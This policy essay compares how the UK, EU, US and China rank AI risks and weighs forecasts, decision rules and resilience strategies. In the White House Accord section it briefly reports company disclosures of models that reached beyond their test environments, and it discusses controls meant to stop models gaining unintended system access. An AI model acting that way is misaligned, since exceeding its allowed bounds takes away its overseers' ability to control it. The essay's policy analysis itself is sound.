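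The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how risks are scored for likelihood and impact. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2 percent, 2 means 0.2 to 1 percent, 3 means 1 to 5 percent, 4 means 5 to 25 percent, and 5 means above 25 percent. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy, and the score is based on the most severe. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, as does a major failure of the water supply.

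Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of malicious acts over only two, because threats from attackers change faster. The shorter period makes attacks look less likely on the grid than they are. For example, a cyberattack with a 3 percent chance of happening within two years scores 3 for likelihood. If the danger stays constant, its chance over five years is about 7 percent, which would score 4 if it were a flood.

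AI does not have its own place on the grid. The UK government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that does gradual damage, rather than an acute one that needs an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 describes 26 chronic risks, including climate change and antimicrobial resistance, but does not score or rank them. Officials thought probabilities were less useful for systemic, enduring problems, so they relied on workshops and scenarios.

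The four-page AI entry covers harms including biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and help for attackers, but not AI systems that escape human control. It lists several measures, such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but according to the analysis, the listed measures may not be current policy.

Job losses fit the chronic category well, since they have no start date and need no emergency response, but AI-assisted cyberattacks fit it less well. To cover such cases, the government requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how AI makes it worse, so the scores for cyberattacks or biological weapons include AI's effect. This is practical because a water company under attack needs much the same plan whether or not the attacker used AI. But readers can't see how much AI has added to any score, and a danger that only AI could cause has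 no existing entry in which to be counted.

Loss of control is such a danger. In February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next national register would include it. He replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026) that the science department's own AI risk register included it, but he gave no scores. The new national register, published that July, added seven risks, including attacks on data infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control.

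The House of Lords Library notes that the likelihood and potential harm of loss of control are uncertain. This uncertainty is a weak reason to leave loss of control out of the register, which scores other events that are just as hard to estimate, such as a nuclear miscalculation between foreign powers.

If ministers accepted the estimates of Saeri and colleagues' panel, they would give many AI risks a likelihood score of 4, the same as a pandemic. The panel judged worldwide harm, so the impact score for Britain alone might be lower. Still, the two documents imply very different priorities, and the government has not explained in the register why it disagrees with the panel.

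### Tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties directly to its categories. It sorts uses of AI into tiers and has a separate tier for the most capable general-purpose models:

| Category | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | A ban |
| High-risk uses | Software that analyses CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications | Risk management, data quality, human oversight |
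| Uses that could deceive | Chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| Other uses | Spam filters | Few or no new duties |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The leading language models | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Legislators judged this risk in advance for whole categories of use, so nobody calculates it to place an ordinary product in a tier. A company can usually find out its duties by reading a list. However, software screening 50 applicants falls in the same tier as software screening 5 million, even though the second could do far more harm.

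The Act assigns models to the systemic-risk tier differently: it presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Officials can check this number before anyone has been harmed, but it measures the size of the training run rather than how dangerous the model is.

A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties, which apply whether or not they sign the code. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), three of the four groups that drafted the code dealt with systemic risk, and the fourth covered transparency and copyright.

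The code has two lists of risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the broad one, which covers threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Developers must consider these types and decide which risks their own model poses. The short list names four risks that every signatory must always assess, as an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out:

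- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Developers then analyse each risk and judge whether its level is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and reassess until it is. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also calls for at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.

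The drafters chose the short list without a scoring exercise. The Act's preamble had already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control and threats to democracy, along with bias and discrimination. An earlier draft of the code would also have required assessment of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of optional risks.

The law helps explain that demotion. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a simple program can also discriminate against job applicants. Discrimination in hiring also falls under the high-risk tier. People who put present harms first can reply that developers now decide whether to examine general-purpose models for discrimination, and that the high-risk tier's duties do not apply yet.

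The EU has postponed those duties through an amendment that took effect in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive change to the Act. The rules for hiring, education and credit will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into products will apply from August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one aim was to give companies the technical standards they need before the duties begin.

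The amendment also expanded the top tier. From 2 December 2026 it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These bans take effect a year before the duties for hiring software, which were in the Act from the start. A high tier doesn't guarantee early action, because rules that depend on standards, documents and inspections need much more preparation than a ban on a narrow product.

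### Guidance for risk managers

Guidance leaves more of the ranking to the organisations that use it. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to decide which risks to treat first based on their impact, their likelihood, and the resources or methods available to deal with them. The last criterion resembles tractability, which the UK register's grid leaves out. An organisation can then reduce a risk, transfer it to someone else (by buying insurance, for example), avoid it by not using the system, or accept it.

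NIST also says that an organisation should safely halt development and use of an AI system if severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, until it can manage the danger. But NIST does not set what level of risk is tolerable, so a hospital and a bank can rank the same fault differently while both follow the framework. This flexibility suits a framework meant for every industry, but a regulator can't use the framework to show that one of them chose wrongly.

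In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre released AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which sorts risks into five grades, from low to extremely severe. The grade depends on the setting in which a system is used, how capable it is, and how widely people use it. A modest program could receive a high grade because it runs part of a power grid, and a chatbot could receive one because hundreds of millions of people use it.

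The EU considers some of the same features, but separately. The setting determines the tier for a use, and computing power helps determine the tier for a model. Combining them, as the Chinese framework does, should give a better estimate of expected harm. However, that framework offers principles rather than a formula, so two assessors could grade the same system differently. It is also guidance, so a grade has legal force only if a regulator writes it into a rule.

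### The White House Accord

The United States has no law like the AI Act, and its federal government has negotiated with companies instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of its board.

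The Accord names certain risks but doesn't rank them. The controls are to cover areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways. Three of these concerns overlap with the EU's short list. The Accord doesn't name discrimination, or manipulation, which is on the EU list. The choice of risks was probably influenced by recent disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

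The dates came two months later. In October Trump had announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On December 3 members of the task force met the companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the resulting schedule:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
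|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim for a board committee to have met to review compliance |

The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. An auditor could help write good standards, but might also go easy on a client that can still choose its own standards. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord doesn't specify who picks the auditors or which standards they apply, and has no penalties. The written audit standard that Gekker and colleagues suggested as a project would help settle which standards the auditors apply.

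Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the text says it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

The clear advantage of negotiation is that companies may accept terms from a friendly government that they would resist in a law. Meta refused to sign the EU code in 2025 but signed the Accord. But a company can agree to have an auditor without agreeing to much about what the auditor does.

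Negotiated arrangements can also be secret. In August 2026, leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review their most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials did not publish the framework at the time. Smaller developers and the public therefore could not tell which risks the reviewers would test for first, or what result would cause concern.

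### Choosing the instrument

A government that has ranked a risk highly still has to decide whether to write a law, fund research or call a meeting. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law and AI, breaks this choice down into the harm a policy addresses, the actor it targets and the tool it uses. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The primer argues that calling them all "AI legislation" hides how little they have in common. For example, Colorado's AI Act addresses biased decisions, while California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from advanced models.

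Here is how the questions might apply to two harms:

| Question | Biased hiring software | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Unfair decisions spread across many people | Mass deaths, which nobody can reverse |
| Which actor? | Employers and their software suppliers | Developers of the most capable models |
| Which tool? | Testing duties and a regulator that investigates complaints | Tests before release, plus vaccines and other defences |

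For hiring software, the answers depend on who has the information and who can go to court. A language model that sorts CVs unfairly may be harmless when it drafts letters, so a rule for all its uses would be too broad. Employers and suppliers know how they use it. Lawsuits alone would probably compensate too few people, because a rejected applicant may never learn the reason and may not be able to afford a lawyer. The regulator also has to decide what counts as fair, and LawAI reports that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible.

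Compensation after a biological attack is no substitute for preventing it, and the attacker may be anonymous or abroad. Both are reasons to regulate earlier on the path from a computer chip to a harm, where governments can reach a few large companies. LawAI lists seven groups of actors along this path, and chip makers and cloud providers are the easiest to monitor because there are few of them. But restricting chips would also slow medical research, and even a rule for models could block questions about viruses that vaccine researchers need to ask. LawAI therefore recommends strengthening defences where possible, for instance through better ventilation and faster vaccine development.

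The primer also applies the legal principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues placed most responsibility on developers and governance bodies, but the party that can prevent harm most cheaply can vary within a single case. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more careful, the company offering it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked with a doctor.

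Difficulty of enforcement can rule out an otherwise promising policy tool. LawAI notes that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. A smaller fine can also cost an offender more on average if detection is more likely. A $10 million fine with a 2 percent chance of detection costs $200,000 on average, while a $1 million fine with a 50 percent chance costs $500,000. A government with a small budget may therefore do better to pay for inspectors than to raise penalties. It may also do better to set conditions on what it buys, fund defensive technology or use competition law than to create a new rule.

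The primer is more useful for designing a policy than for setting priorities. It describes seven design factors, such as enforceability and the effect on the concentration of power, without weighting them, and acknowledges that they conflict. For example, models that anyone can download may spread power more widely, but they also make it harder to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

In an earlier British guide, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) similarly tied nine recommendations to stages in the life of an AI system and deliberately did not quantify or compare the risks. The guide therefore doesn't help a minister who can afford only two of the recommendations decide which to choose.

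### Do published rankings change decisions?

No published expert ranking is known to have changed the EU code, the UK register or the White House Accord. Evidence of influence would have to show that officials used a ranking and would otherwise have decided differently. A match between a policy and a ranking doesn't show this, because officials and experts read the same news and often consult the same people.

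The 2024 survey on measures against systemic risks is the best candidate for a ranking that shaped government rules. It was written to inform the EU code, which includes versions of all three of its leading measures: incident reporting, risk assessment and outside testing. But the first two would have been in the code anyway, because the AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and assess risks before the survey appeared.

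The case that the survey influenced the code is stronger for outside testing, because the Act did not clearly require it. The code normally requires independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The survey may have helped supporters of outside testing, but so may many other things. Audits already had broad expert support in 2023, and the drafters revised the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* after reviewing feedback from stakeholders.

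The code also differs from the survey in the risks it covers. Of the survey's four risks, only weapons appears on the code's short list in nearly the same form. Disruption of infrastructure and damage to democracy overlap with the code's categories of cyber offence and manipulation, and discrimination is missing.

The Accord also matches expert opinion. Its standards and audits are voluntary, and the American panel surveyed by Romanosky and colleagues had rated mandatory ones poorly. But the experts' ratings were partly predictions of what this administration would accept, so the match may show only that they predicted well.

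Expert advice shaped an AI law in California, although the experts did not rank their recommendations. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to reflect the report, and Newsom signed the bill that September. The experts were advising someone who had asked for their advice and had the power to sign the law, an advantage few survey teams have.

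A government's own ranking can have more effect. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register for years before COVID-19. In 2024, the official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and criticised planners for relying on a single scenario, influenza. The scenario behind the high ranking affected what people prepared for, although the ranking had not led them to prepare well.

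More often, events change the ranking. The 2026 register added "digital resilience failure" after a faulty software update from the company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide in July 2024, and its entry on national power failure draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Policy can also change the ranking. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register because Britain no longer depended on them.

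Events also changed American policy. Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that fifteen months later the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos had accelerated the shift. Many experts had ranked cyberattacks high among AI risks for years, but seeing what the models could do influenced officials more visibly than those rankings had.

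Even a government that agrees with a ranking may lack the legal authority to act on it. False information is among the five most severe risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues, and over half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material. Federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws because the laws could suppress protected speech such as satire. Better evidence of how severe the risk is would not remove that obstacle, although a narrower law might.

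Governments may carry out one measure but not another that serves the same goal, because of differences in cost and practical difficulty. The 2025 US AI Action Plan aimed to give researchers more access to computing power by sharing resources and creating a better financial market for it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the sharing programme has supported more than 600 research teams, but finds no sign of a federal market. The programme could draw on resources from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors, whereas a market would have needed new institutions and rules.

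Politics can also change which risks are on the list. The Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. The administration made this recommendation because it objected to treating these as risks that government guidance on AI should cover, not because of new evidence about their likelihood or severity.

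Rankings may have more influence before an event forces a decision, when they can affect which proposals are ready in time. The six companies that signed the Accord have to hire auditors within weeks, and they can only use audit standards that already exist. A funder who had followed the security ranking by Gekker and colleagues could have funded such a standard months earlier.

Researchers could test the 2024 survey's influence more directly by comparing successive drafts of the EU code. The first draft came out in the same month as the survey, so researchers could look for measures that experts rated highly and that became stricter in the second or third draft. They would then have to ask the drafters why they made those changes.

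## How rankings change with beliefs about the future

Two experts can agree on what a measure would do and still rank it differently because they expect different futures. A ten-year program to train AI inspectors is worth a lot if the most dangerous systems are 25 years away, but much less if they are three years away. Experts' ratings already reflect these expectations, so no formula applied afterwards can remove them.

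### How timelines reorder two measures

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. Measure A is an emergency programme to secure the data centres that hold the leading models. It cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if very capable AI arrives soon, but achieves nothing if the AI arrives later, because companies will have replaced the equipment by then. Measure B trains inspectors for a future regulator. It cuts the risk by 0.5 points if very capable AI arrives soon, when few inspectors have qualified, and by 2 points otherwise.

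| Measure | Effect if AI arrives soon | Effect if it arrives later | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: secure the data centres | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B: train inspectors | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

A planner who maximises expected value weights each effect by its probability. If p is the chance of early arrival, A is the better choice when

$$3p > 0.5p + 2(1-p)$$

A has a larger expected effect than B when p is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. If p is 60 percent, the expected effect is 1.8 points for A and 1.1 for B. If p is 30 percent, it is 0.9 points for A and 1.55 for B.

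A planner who distrusts every estimate of the chance that AI arrives soon can compare regrets instead. Regret is the difference between the effect of a choice and the effect of the best choice in the same future. The worst regret from choosing A is 2 points, if AI arrives later, and the worst from choosing B is 2.5 points, if it arrives soon. A planner who minimises the worst regret therefore chooses A, whatever the odds. Even if the chance of early arrival were only 5 percent, the planner would choose A, although its expected effect would be 0.15 points and B's would be about 1.9.

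Another cautious rule is to choose the measure whose worst outcome is better. This rule favours B, which always achieves at least 0.5 points. Specialists can supply the four effects in the table, but they have no special authority over which of these rules a government should follow.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2050 and a 25 percent chance that it would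 arrive by 2039. The median superforecaster gave a 50 percent chance by 2047.

Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. A planner who accepts these estimates and takes "soon" to mean before 2040 should choose B. The chance would pass 44 percent only around 2053, which is too distant for an emergency programme.

Others expect much earlier dates. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 from three forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The forecasts were for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, which is at least as demanding a definition. All three gave at least even odds of such AI by 2035, so they should choose A.

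Surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 show a similar divide between AI company staff and the public. In August, 91 percent of 1,334 Anthropic staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a September survey of 7,613 adults, the public figure was 44 percent.

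Anthropic staff and the public mostly agreed about what AI can do now and disagreed mainly about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought existing AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do research on its own by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. Staff have an interest in optimism, because high expectations raise the value of companies that sell AI, but they also use the technology every day.

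Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A ranking that reports only an average hides the disagreement.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They reject three ways a forecaster might try to justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

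Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past cases, but human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. Forecasters can learn little from the industrial revolution about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would reflect current technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

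A forecaster could also use a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while the median superforecaster said 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past scores can't show who is right about such rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 percent confidence that the other is better.

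They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to justify restrictions on what people may build, and that a number its own author can't explain doesn't justify them.

The argument applies only partly to the rankings of AI risks. Saeri and colleagues asked about the next five years, so people can check in 2030 whether AI caused a $100 billion loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as economic effects, but say policymakers should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' numbers. Saeri and colleagues published the panel's reasons, which partly answers this complaint. The argument applies more strongly to ratings of importance and tractability, because nobody can check a "4 out of 5" against events.

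The essay argues that restricting AI development would increase the risk. One reader replied below it that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't make their own prediction more certain.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities show who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement scenario planning. Someone who says only that a danger is "serious" can never be proved wrong. This is a good reason to record near-term forecasts, but a weak one for recording forecasts about 2100, which can't be checked for decades.

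*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately instead of folding it into a single probability. One expert may give catastrophe a 25 percent chance after weighing strong evidence, while another gives the same figure knowing almost nothing. Lohn illustrates the proposal with a six-sided die that has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is one in six. At least two sides are blank, so the "plausibility" of rolling a star is four in six. The difference, three in six, is ignorance about the hidden sides.

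Lohn's method could help with the choice between A and B. If the evidence for early arrival gives a belief of 20 percent and a plausibility of 70 percent, the 44 percent threshold lies between them, and the evidence doesn't settle which option ranks higher. If the plausibility is only 35 percent, B ranks higher. This treats belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on the probability, which Lohn warns is not always valid when experts contradict one another.

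### Resilience as an alternative

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They favour resilience (preparing society to limit and absorb harm) over nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI).

They describe three groups of resilience measures as "no regret" policies. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds capacity, for instance through technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also recommend, more cautiously, measures such as releasing open models. These could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed, so support for them still depends on beliefs about the future.

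A policy can pass this "no regret" test without being the best choice. Measures A and B both pass because neither does harm in either future, so the test can't help a government choose between them if it can afford only one. The same problem arises among resilience measures, for example when a health ministry must choose between protecting hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

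The case against nonproliferation also depends on timing. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions cause little delay. But AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. To someone who expects that, a delay of a few months at the right moment could be very valuable.

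Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many bodies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Resilience may therefore be less tractable than it looks, particularly in the United States.

People who disagree about the future of AI can still support some of the same measures. In an essay published by Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor joined the forecasters behind *AI 2027* in supporting independent audits, whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the technology but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

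### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that a focus on existential risk distracts from harms people can already observe. It could divert money, legislative time or public attention from those harms, and the evidence differs for each.

The effect on funding is the least clear. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals excluded most work on present harms, but its donors also fund malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. If they gave less to work on catastrophic AI risks, the money might go to those causes rather than to research on present AI harms such as biased hiring software.

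Legislative time is harder to expand, and a committee that spends a month on biological weapons can't spend that month on discrimination in hiring. There is some evidence of this trade-off in the EU, where the code of practice made assessing large-scale discrimination optional and the duties for hiring software start late. But the change to the code had a legal explanation and the delay had a practical one, so neither proves that attention to catastrophic risks displaced work on discrimination.

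Fears of rogue AI show little sign of distracting the public from other AI risks. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports on a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans that YouGov conducted for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Job losses worried 64 percent of them, loss of independent thinking 56 percent and misinformation 52 percent. AI that goes rogue and destroys civilisation came last, at 27 percent.

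This order differs from that of Saeri and colleagues' panel, which ranked overreliance on AI only 20th of 24 for severity. The severity scale may miss part of people's worry about overreliance, but fear is also an imperfect measure of harm. For example, only about one in five of those worried about losing their independence of thought said they would struggle if AI disappeared.

Even people who count every death equally can rank the same programmes differently if they disagree about how likely a disaster is. Suppose one programme would certainly prevent 100 deaths, while another would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The second prevents 1,000 deaths on average, so it ranks higher. But if the chance of disaster is actually 0.01 percent, reducing it by a tenth prevents only ten deaths on average, and the first programme ranks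 higher. Hundredfold disagreements like this are common in estimates of the chance of extinction.

People who put preventing catastrophes first also argue that nobody can undo a catastrophe, while a company can fix biased software. Their critics can answer that fixing the software won't give back the years someone lost after being wrongly refused work. Better forecasts would not settle that part of the dispute.

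Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related concern about treating old dangers as AI risks. Controls on dangerous materials and laboratory equipment work against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. A ranking that covers only AI-specific measures would leave out these controls, even if they were the best use of the money.

### Working backwards from the goal

Other critics object that polls are the wrong way to find intermediate goals. These critics would start from the desired end, such as avoiding an AI catastrophe, and work backward, asking what must be true just before it, and then before that. They would test each step for weaknesses and search widely for available options. This could uncover a necessary goal that no survey respondent had thought of. They still see surveys as useful for showing people what others already believe.

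One example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe it as a proposal rather than a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development under terms that neither could break undetected. To make such terms possible, the two countries would need joint control over the supply of new chips and shared knowledge of where all existing chips are.

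A panel asked only about joint control of chips might rate it close to useless, because China could rely on chips it already had. A panel asked only about finding existing chips might rate that just as low, because new ones would keep arriving. Scoring each measure separately would therefore put both near the bottom of a list, even though together they could make an agreement enforceable.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence between two broad goals. People need arrangements for living alongside AI that leave them meaningful control, and they need enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. Risks can also depend on one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) argues that AI risks emerge from interactions among technical capabilities,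 institutions and infrastructure, which a list of separate risks can easily leave out.

But a plan made by working backwards can fail because of a single step, a problem that item-by-item rankings avoid. If a plan has five necessary steps and each has an independent 70 percent chance of success, the whole plan has a 17 percent chance. A funder who pays for three steps may get nothing. People also have to agree on the outcome they want and how to reach it, and Muehlhauser's experienced colleagues had found little agreement even on which goals would help.

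A survey could capture some of the dependence between projects by asking experts about pairs. Gekker and colleagues' 68 projects form 2,278 pairs, far too many for a workshop, but the top 20 form only 190. Experts could first mark the few pairs in which one project needs the other, then score the two projects in each of those pairs together.

A proposed standard for governing transformative AI is modeled on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a shared list of aims for reducing poverty and protecting the planet. The proposal groups recommendations from about 50 overviews under three goals: creating safe AI, keeping deployed AI safe, and helping society withstand disruption. It divides these goals into nine subgoals and uses arrows to show dependencies. For example, developers need the technical means to build safe AI before regulators can establish good safety practices. The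 arrows help with deciding the order of work, but they don't show how much to spend on each goal. The proposal lists a fuller map of the dependencies as a next step.

### Planning for several futures

Robust decision-making is a way to plan without first agreeing on the most likely future. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes it as analyzing many scenarios and several objectives to improve decisions rather than predictions. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using it for AI governance. Analysts would generate thousands of scenarios and design policies that perform well in almost all of them, partly because the policies adapt as events unfold.

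Suppose the government in the earlier example wants to cut the risk by at least 1 point whether AI arrives soon or later. Measure A alone misses that target if AI arrives later, and B alone misses it if AI arrives soon. Spending a third of the budget on A and two-thirds on B cuts the risk by 1.33 points in both cases, provided each measure's effect is proportional to its funding. That may not hold for data centres, because if they are secure only when every entrance is, a third of the money may buy no security.

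Analysts can still rely on beliefs about likelihood without noticing. An analyst who prefers a policy because it works in 9,000 of 10,000 scenarios is treating those scenarios as equally likely, even though whoever wrote the software chose how many of them would have advanced AI arriving early.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the institutions, legal powers and access to information they would need to regulate well later. They say this capacity is useful in many futures and takes years to build. Because AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, they think that governments should spend almost unlimited amounts on building it, and that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be justified.

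That argument largely avoids the question of priorities because it assumes that money is plentiful, but skilled staff and legislative time would still be scarce. Like measure B, the strategy also achieves less if AI arrives soon, because building capacity takes years. Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive regulatory response may become necessary if dire risks are already appearing.

Governments can also rehearse particular crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants, including senior officials, responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Exercises like these can expose a missing legal power or an unclear chain of command that a questionnaire would not reveal. But all ten used the same scenario, and Britain's COVID-19 inquiry criticised planners for relying on just one.

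A funder could instead split its budget between people who expect very capable AI soon and people who don't, and let each group spend its share according to its own ranking. In the example, putting five-ninths of the money into A and the rest into B would reduce the worst regret to about 1.1 points, compared with 2 for A alone. SFF's S-process already works somewhat like this, since one enthusiastic recommender can fund a project that others consider worthless.

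Dividing a budget among worldviews works well for research, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls an area where compromise is healthy. It works less well for laws, because a funder could end up paying one group to promote open models and another to restrict them, and a legislature can't both require a licence and not require one. The funder must also decide how much each worldview gets, which is hard without some view of how likely each is to be right.

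### How quickly rankings age

Beliefs about the future can change faster than researchers repeat their surveys. These are the dates of the main ratings, with later events that bear on them:

| Ranking | When experts gave ratings | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk survey | By November 2024 | The EU code of July 2025 included versions of its three leading measures |
| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024 to March 2025 | Funding for AI safety grew sharply in 2025 and 2026 |
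| Romanosky and colleagues | January and February 2025 | US officials considered licensing models, and six companies accepted voluntary audits |
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | Mythos showed new hacking abilities in 2026 |
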